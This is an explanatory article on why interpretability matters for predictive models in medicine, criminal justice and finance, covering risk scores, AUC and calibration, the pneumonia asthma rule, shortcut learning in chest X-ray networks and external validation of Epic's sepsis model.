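# Why interpretability matters for machine-learning models used in medicine, criminal justice and financial markets

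## What an opaque model is and who needs to understand it

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns its inputs into an output. Many predictive models are opaque, because they combine so many numbers that nobody can trace the result or because their owners keep the workings secret. The people who rely on these models or are affected by them see only a score. This opacity matters most when the score affects someone's health, liberty or money.

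In medicine, models estimate which patients will deteriorate, return to hospital or develop a disease, and some recommend treatments. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of the non-federal US acute-care hospitals surveyed had predictive AI connected to their health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. In criminal justice, courts and parole boards consult scores for the risk of reoffending when they decide on bail, sentencing or release. This practice is older than computers, and *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) dates one parole score to 1928. In finance, lenders estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and investors use models to decide what to buy and sell. The credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a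 fairly simple statistical method, and gives interpretability as a reason, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016).

### Training and scoring a model

Most of these models come from supervised learning. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes. For example, the data might cover several thousand people who left prison, listing each person's age, criminal record and whether police arrested them again within three years. An algorithm then searches for the settings of a formula, called parameters, that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. The developer keeps some cases out of this search, and the finished model's performance on those held-out cases is its test score.

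The held-out cases are needed because a flexible formula can fit chance patterns in its training data, which statisticians call overfitting. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that an overfitted model usually ranks new patients by risk less accurately than it ranked patients in development. It also tends to overestimate risk for high-risk patients and underestimate it for low-risk patients.

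A trained model can still be small enough to work by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
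| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total score ranges from −1 to 4, and the corresponding risks are 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A man of 22 with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets one point for his arrests and one for his age. His total is 2, so his estimated risk is 73.1%. With the same record at 25, he would score 1 and his estimated risk would be 50%. At 40, he would score 0 and it would be 26.9%. The percentages come from a standard curve, risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1)), which converts any score to a value between 0 and 1.

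An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose these points by searching the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the combination that best fitted the data, with a penalty for each extra item to keep the list short. A judge can check the sum in seconds and can also see what it omits, such as the seriousness of the current charge.

A common measure of how well such a model performs is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which depends only on how the model ranks people. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the person who was arrested again has a higher score than the person who was not, counting every such pair of held-out people. If two people with scores of 3 and 1 were arrested again, and three people with scores of 2, 0 and −1 were not, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

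Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people with an estimated risk of 10% go on to have the event. Ustun and Rudin summarize calibration as a single number, the average gap between each person's predicted risk and the observed rate among everyone with the same score.

A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every predicted risk makes the percentages wrong but leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. Giving everyone the average risk produces perfect calibration with an AUC of 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two heart-disease models on 2 million UK patients. It was an external validation, meaning that the data came from places or times not used to build the models. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but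 NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered above a 20% ten-year risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

Researchers nonetheless report calibration far less often than ranking, and calibration can also fail when a model is used at a new hospital. If that hospital sees fewer cases of a disease than the one where the developer trained the model, the estimates may be systematically too high. Local checks would catch this, but not every hospital checks every model. In a survey by Chang and colleagues, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% checked all or most for bias.

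### What a test score leaves out

Calculating AUC and calibration requires only a model's predictions and the actual outcomes. Lipton argues that someone who has seen a good test score and still wants to know how the model works must care about something those data do not capture. According to Lipton, people ask for interpretability when the training objective does not match the real consequences of using the model.

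A model's performance score can leave out different things. An employer wants a hiring model that finds productive staff and also obeys the law, but only the first goal is easy to turn into a number. A medical researcher may want to know what causes a disease when the model finds only correlations. A police force may have a model that forecasts recorded crime accurately and still worry that the records reflect past over-policing of some neighbourhoods. Using a model may also change the setting, as with a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.

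A demand for interpretability is therefore often a demand for something more specific, which is worth identifying. Lipton suggests that richer performance measures could partly meet some of these demands. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, also imagines people who insist that an automated lender must understand what a loan is, a demand that no technique for interpreting a supervised model could meet.

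### Ways of following a model

Researchers have used the word "interpretable" for several properties. Lipton sorts them into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model itself works and comes in three forms.

- **Simulatability**: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. The five-item arrest score passes easily.
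- **Decomposability**: each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning of its own, such as "being 18 to 24 at release adds one point".
- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training procedure, even if the resulting model is large. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, come with no such general guarantee.

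A model can have one of these properties without the others. A decision tree with thousands of branches is too large to understand as a whole, but a doctor could still follow its prediction for one patient, which may take only ten yes-or-no questions. Decomposability can also mislead, because the meaning of a weight depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency is useful to an engineer who must retrain a model, but it doesn't help a defendant challenge a prediction.

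A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. It may be a sentence of text, a heat map over an X-ray, a set of similar past cases, or a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the result. This lets the developer keep a complicated model and whatever accuracy it has, but the explanation may have low fidelity, meaning that it doesn't closely match what the model computes. Lipton describes a system in which one program chose actions and a second learned to explain them by imitating human players' explanations. The second program's sentences could sound sensible whether or not they described how the first program made its choices.

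Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this second way. No one can inspect the workings of a doctor's brain, and a doctor's stated reasons may differ from the process that produced the diagnosis. Journalists and social scientists have found that in university admissions, talk of an applicant's "leadership" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An explanation meant to satisfy its audience can also disguise discrimination by a model.

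Lipton rejects the common view that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. No one can work through the calculations of a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and a weight tells the reader little if nobody can describe its input in words. A buyer who is told that a product "is a decision tree" therefore still needs to know how large the tree is and what its inputs mean to judge whether it is interpretable.

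A model is interpretable, in the useful sense, if its own form lets a person follow how its inputs produce its output. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models, but adds that the standard has to vary by field, since a short list of items suits a criminal record but not the pixels of a scan. A readable model can still be wrong. Lipton notes that linear models pick up accidental correlations just as neural networks do, and that they do not necessarily reveal causes. But a reader has a better chance of noticing such problems when the model is readable.

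### Complexity and secrecy

A black box is a model that people cannot follow. According to Rudin, this may be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or because it is proprietary and its owner does not let anyone inspect it. Both reasons apply to some models.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use widely in bail and parole decisions, shows why the distinction matters. It draws on more than 130 factors, and defendants cannot see how it weighs them. Experts designed it around surveys, without using a machine-learning algorithm. Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it.

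Researchers who can inspect a complicated model at least know which variables it uses and what form it takes, and they can analyse it part by part. If a model is secret, they may be unable even to submit test cases, however simple it is. Disclosure would do much to make a simple secret model understandable, but publishing the parameters of a large neural network would barely help a defendant understand it.

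A company that sells predictions and wants to keep its model secret also has a reason to make the model more complicated than the task requires, because outsiders can reverse-engineer a very simple model from its outputs. A buyer who hears that a product is too complex to explain might ask how much of the complexity improves the predictions.

### Who asks, and for what

A model's opacity also depends on who is trying to understand it. A bank's engineers may understand a credit model thoroughly while an applicant knows only that the bank rejected the application. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, therefore propose that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say to whom and for what purpose. They distinguish six roles, including those who build a system, those who use it to make decisions, those affected by the decisions and those who examine the system.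 In medicine, courts and finance, most people who need to understand a model belong to one of five audiences.

| Who asks | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To find and correct errors | An engineer whose diagnostic model does badly at one hospital |
| User | To know when to override the output | A judge with facts about the case that the score omits |
| Auditor | To check compliance | A reviewer who tests a lender's model for discrimination |
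| Affected person | Grounds to object | An applicant whom a bank has refused |
| Supervisor | To limit the risk to others | A financial regulator whose concern is losses beyond the firm |

The boundaries between roles are less firm than they look in a table. In Tomsett and colleagues' bail scenario, the defendant's lawyers become examiners once there is an appeal. In their medical scenario, the researchers could not agree on who makes the decision, because the doctor acts on the model's advice and is responsible for the treatment, but the patient has the final say.

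Some of these audiences want incompatible things. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender fears, with some reason, that applicants who know this will game the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to a credit score, by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending, which makes them no more able to repay.

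Auditors examine past decisions, so they need something the others mostly don't. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an investigator needs the explanation as it stood at the time of the decision, and may also want to vary the inputs to see how the model's output would have changed. This requires stored records or a preserved copy of the model, which can take a lot of resources if the owner keeps updating it.

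The affected person needs contestability, the ability to dispute a decision and have it corrected. Lipton derives two conditions from this. The explanation must give clear reasons that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. "Your application scored poorly" fails the first condition, while "You have missed four payments" meets both if the applicant can produce bank statements and someone at the bank has the power to act on them. Lipton found little research at the time that addressed contestability.

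*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports, from interviews with organisations, that the most common users of explanations were developers debugging their own models. Several obstacles kept organisations from showing explanations to end users or to people affected by the decisions. An explanation feature in a product supplied to a hospital or court may therefore be a debugging tool, and the hospital or court should ask whether anyone has tested it with clinicians, patients or defendants.

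## Finding errors that test scores do not show

A held-out test measures how well a model predicts cases like those it was trained on. If the training data contain a misleading pattern, the held-out cases usually contain it too, so a model that relies on the pattern still scores well. Researchers have caught such errors by inspecting the model itself and by testing it on data from other places, but neither method catches every error.

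### The asthma rule

In the 1990s a US research project on cheaper health care compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models built from the records of 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 more. The models included logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 parameters and a set of if-then rules. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other across the whole range tested.

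The rules came from a program described by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A typical rule labelled patients under 23 low-risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. One version of the rules achieved this, labelling 1,521 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died.

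*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned from patient records that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors believe asthma raises that risk, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a doctor followed the model and sent asthmatic patients home, those patients would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

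The test could not reveal this, because every patient in it had also been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that using the models to decide who goes home required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but that assumption was false for asthmatics.

Neither of the 1990s papers reports the asthma rule, so the story depends on an account that Caruana, who had worked on the original comparison, published with colleagues two decades later. But their newer model found the same pattern in the same records, which is good evidence that the pattern was there.

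The neural network had been a strong candidate for a clinical trial. On one of the project's datasets its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, which they knew how to fix, for example by dropping the asthma input and retraining. They rejected the network because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

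### An additive model that a doctor can edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a generalized additive model, or GAM. Logistic regression gives each numerical input one weight, so the input's effect on the score is a straight line. A GAM gives each input its own curve, which can bend, jump or flatten out. The version they used, called a GA2M, also includes some terms for pairs of inputs:

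log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the amount that input j adds for this patient, and fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the amount that a pair of inputs adds. Each single-input term can be drawn as a graph and each pair as a heat map. Training fits the single-input curves first, then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps the best. With 46 inputs there were 1,035 possible pairs, of which the model kept 10, so the complete model can be shown in 56 plots.

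The researchers used all 14,199 patients from the earlier study, with the same split between training and testing. The additive models came out slightly ahead:

| Model | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.858 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| LogitBoost (many small decision trees combined) | 0.849 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

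The GA2M's asthma graph showed the familiar error of asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. For an 82-year-old patient with asthma, the baseline is about −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and the patient's age adds 0.20. The paper shows the asthma term only as a graph, so this example assumes a value of −0.3, and it assumes that everything else contributes zero. The first row below gives the total converted to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^−total). The other rows show the two repairs that Caruana and colleagues suggest, deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

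| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.297 | 9.1% |
| 0, deleted | −1.997 | 12.0% |
| +0.3, redrawn | −1.697 | 15.5% |

If a hospital admitted everyone with a predicted risk of death above 10%, it would send this patient home under the unedited model and admit them after either repair. A term of −0.3 multiplies any patient's predicted odds of death by e^−0.3, or about 0.74. Deleting a term introduces no overall bias, because each term averages zero over the training patients.

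The data include no asthmatics treated at home, so they cannot show which of the two repairs is better. Deleting the term treats asthmatics as average patients, which still underestimates the danger if their untreated risk is much higher. Someone with medical knowledge has to estimate that risk.

The other graphs revealed more problems that an AUC would not have shown. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive treatment was again the cause. The original team had missed both patterns. The heart-rate graph was oddly flat in the middle, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

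### Whether the model was wrong

A serious reply to the asthma story is that the model made no mistake. It predicted who would die given the care that hospitals normally provide, and its prediction for asthmatics was right. A hospital could even use such a model to find patients who do badly under standard care and might need more. The error was to use it to decide who would be safe without hospital care. On this view, asthma isn't special, because every patient's outcome depended on treatment that the data left out. If the data included full treatment records, even a simple model would learn that asthmatics do badly without intensive care. The lesson would be to work out which decisions a dataset can support, test the model on those decisions and restrict it to them.

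Much of this is correct. The problem was that the data did not fit the decision, as Cooper and colleagues' stated assumption shows. Editing the asthma term corrects the prediction for patients with asthma, but predictions for every other group still depend on past treatment.

The proposed remedy is hard to carry out, though. Treatment records would help only if enough asthmatics had gone without intensive care, and those who went without it were probably the milder cases. Testing the real decision, whether to admit a patient or not, means sending some patients home. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to make that choice at random, and suggested a trial that would randomly give some doctors access to the model. Such a trial could show good results on average even if asthmatics did worse, and the harm would be missed unless researchers checked asthmatics' outcomes separately.

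The team already knew that inpatient data might mislead them, and by reading the rule they learned which patients would suffer, before any patient was at risk. This supports a narrower claim than the one Caruana (2017) made in a later talk, that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients. The team might also have found the problem by asking doctors which pneumonia patients get unusual care, or by switching the asthma input on and off in the neural network and watching the prediction change. Testing each input this way is feasible with 46 inputs, although harmful combinations would be harder to find.

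### Models that recognise the hospital

A network that works on images takes pixels as inputs and may have millions of parameters, so it has no equivalent of the asthma term to read. Such networks are prone to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training data for a reason that will not hold when the network is used.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well models trained on X-rays from some hospitals work on X-rays from others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on new patients from its own source and on outside data.

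| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network also fell to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network fell to 0.717 at the NIH. The combined network's 0.931 is the most revealing figure, because the same network scored only 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients when the researchers tested it on each source separately. Those scores hardly differ from those of the networks trained on one source.

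This happened because pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's images (34.2%) than in the NIH's (1.2%). The AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and in the pooled test many of those pairs matched a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank such pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

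A network that the researchers trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of the image revealed the hospital even without them.

To confirm that differences in prevalence cause the problem, the researchers built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both halves had the same 5% rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two sources and 0.732 on patients from Indiana, which was not in the training data. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and only 0.1% of the others had pneumonia, the score on new patients from the two sources rose to 0.899, but the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because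 the data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap is much larger than chance would explain.

Training and testing within a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

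### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of outside testing

During the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from separate collections, so a network could use any difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of model to see what it relied on. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. For an external test, they used images from the Valencia region of Spain.

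The networks did well on held-out images from the original collections but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the original data produced a similar drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The researchers also tried simpler models, and tried counting a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image. Neither change helped, so shortcuts remained the best explanation for the drop.

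The outside test showed a problem, but the researchers had to look inside the networks to find its cause. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers checked them by altering the images. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The rise multiplied the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the log-odds by 6.57.

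DeGrave and colleagues also found that some potential shortcuts work at other hospitals. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest on outside images too. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both hospitals, a model that has only learned to recognise men will have some success on an outside test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network may learn to find the tube. It could then do well on X-rays from any hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

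The asthma rule would probably have passed an outside test for the same reason. If a second hospital also sent its asthmatics to intensive care, its data would have shown the same link between asthma and lower risk. External validation finds patterns that change from place to place. To find a misleading pattern that exists everywhere, someone has to know which features the model uses and why they predict the outcome.

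Later work suggests that these shortcuts depend largely on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVID-19 X-ray datasets using classifiers that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. It found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

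However, good curation does not guarantee stable performance. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set collected at the same institution over a longer period. A drop like this may come from a shortcut or from ordinary distribution shift, which is a change in the patients, the disease or the equipment. A hospital cannot determine which from the two AUCs alone. These results also do not establish how often the imaging models of 2025 and 2026 rely on shortcuts, so a hospital buying one should ask for outside test results on that product.

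### Repairing a model, and repairing it wrongly

These cases suggest a procedure for a developer, or for a buyer who can make demands of one.

1. Go through the model's terms with someone who knows the field. For each surprising one, ask what could have produced it in the data.
2. Run an external validation, and report each place separately. Pooling the results is what produced the misleading 0.931.
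3. Remove or edit the suspect input.
4. Retrain the model and read it again, because a related input may take over. A pneumonia model without the asthma input still has wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could carry much of the same signal.
5. Retest on data where the suspect pattern does not hold. On the original test set a correct repair may well lower the AUC, since those patients still follow the old pattern.

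Developers can do something similar with images, which have no single input to delete. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia network so that its output did not depend on whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. This network did better than a standard one on data from an outside hospital.

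A person can realistically read 56 graphs, but not every term in a very large model. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or looking only at those that matter most for a particular patient. Either way, a harmful term that affects a small group could rank too low to be noticed.

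Experts can also mistake a real pattern for an error and remove it. In the pneumonia model, the extra risk from cancer was highest for the youngest adults. A reviewer who expects risk to rise with age might flatten that term, but Caruana and colleagues think it reflects a real difference between childhood and adult cancers. Other patterns are hard to judge. Predicted risk jumps at about 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or by chance. It dips after 100, probably because the data include so few patients that old, although people who live that long may be unusually robust.

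Caruana and colleagues suggest retraining on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persists. This would help to expose a chance pattern, but the asthma effect would persist because it came from the way hospitals treated patients. To check for that cause, a reviewer can look in the records for evidence that asthmatics received more intensive care. Evidence of this kind would be a reason to edit the model, and a reviewer who is only surprised by a graph should look for it before making changes.

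## Deciding whether testing can replace understanding

Doctors prescribe many treatments that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. Some researchers think hospitals should also judge predictive models by their results. If they are right, whoever approves a model could ask for better tests instead of having experts read the model, which is how the asthma rule was found.

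### The argument for judging models by results

The philosopher Alex London has called a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes this charge and disputes it.

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood after half a century of use.
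2. Plausible explanations can be false, and acting on them can hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong.
3. Doctors' own judgement is opaque too, especially when they adapt a treatment to a patient unlike those in the trials. A model's accuracy is at least easy to measure.
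4. If a black box is more accurate than a readable model, choosing the readable one means more missed diagnoses and more needless tests. Unless the readable model brings some other benefit that makes up for this, patients die for the sake of an explanation.

The last step of the argument applies only where the black box is more accurate, and a buyer has to check that each time. A careful supporter of the argument also wants much more than a good score on held-out cases. A hospital would restrict the model to tested tasks, run trials that compare patients' outcomes with and without it, and keep checking it after adoption.

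Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe how current explanation techniques can fail when a clinician has to make a decision about an individual patient. Until better techniques exist, they recommend rigorous internal and external validation and advise against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

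This objection concerns post-hoc explanations at the bedside, so it is a weak objection to a short points score that a doctor can add up. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi did recommend using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias.

### When results are enough

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that a model can be both tested and explained. They say that models should be thoroughly tested in any case, and that whether a model also needs an explanation depends on its use. They think the comparison with drugs is misguided, because medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator has to control the ways it can go wrong.

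The X-ray example shows that users must know when a tool is likely to fail, which is not quite the same as following its calculations. The comparison with drugs is also weak because a model's inputs depend on how each hospital records patient information, while an aspirin tablet has the same contents in every hospital. A trial in one place is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a tablet.

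Testing can stand in for understanding when five conditions hold.

| Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The outcome becomes known soon | A forecast of ten-year heart risk takes ten years to check |
| It becomes known for everyone | No court learns what a person it detained would have done if released |
| There are many cases | A trading model may have only a short history of returns |
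| The environment is stable | A new disease can make last year's results worthless |
| The test measures what matters | A billing code for a disease may not match who had it |

The pneumonia models of the 1990s could be tested on thousands of cases whose outcomes were known quickly, but more testing on the same inpatient records would not have exposed the asthma problem.

### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted first and tested later

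Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. Sepsis seems well suited to outcome testing because it is common in hospitals and develops within hours or days. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

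Three years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) independently checked the model's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

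Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how each side defined success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Epic's test had therefore counted the model as correct when it flagged sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

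This version's AUC at other hospitals ranges from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

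| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so the new one is clearly better. But if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of cases. The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model has no reliable score for them, so its AUC does not reflect them.

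This history supports both sides of the argument. The second version, which combines many decision trees, is much harder to follow than the first, a logistic regression, but it performed better at every site. But the first version used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues (2026) list among the likely reasons for its poor results. Anyone who had read the list of inputs could have asked why a model meant to alert doctors relied on a treatment they had already ordered.

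Hospitals have been slow to act on the results. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. The second was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, although no external test of it across several centres had yet appeared.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, took the better approach of testing the model before clinicians used it. They ran the model's second version in the Mass General Brigham hospitals for nearly six months, storing its scores but hiding them from clinicians. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

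The testers also checked whether the model detected sepsis before doctors suspected it. Using the sepsis definition that had given an AUC of 0.89, they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, and the AUC fell to 0.75. Stopping the count at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no comparable drop. A buyer who sees a single AUC for a sepsis model should therefore ask how the testers defined sepsis and when they stopped counting scores.

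### Accuracy in the laboratory and benefit in the clinic

None of these studies measured whether fewer patients died. Hatherley and colleagues' main reply to London is that accuracy alone doesn't help a patient, because someone has to act on the output. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it do well. They are more likely to do so if they are experts, if they have seen it make a mistake, or if it seems opaque.

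Suppose a black-box model catches 80% of cases of a disease but doctors act on only half of its correct alerts, while a readable model catches 70% and doctors act on 80% of its correct alerts. The black box then leads to treatment for 40% of patients with the disease, and the readable model for 56%. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always preferring the more accurate model could itself be a lethal prejudice.

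Their argument shows that this could happen, but they cite no trial in which the less accurate model saved more patients. Doctors who find a model easy to understand may also follow its wrong advice more often. The reply works mainly against people who judge a model only by its laboratory accuracy. It has less force against those who demand trials of patients' outcomes, because such trials already measure the combined effect of the model and the doctors using it.

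Hatherley and colleagues also pointed out in 2022 that there was little evidence that even very accurate medical AI benefited patients. There is now evidence of benefit. A sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, reduced deaths by nearly 20% across dozens of hospitals, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026).

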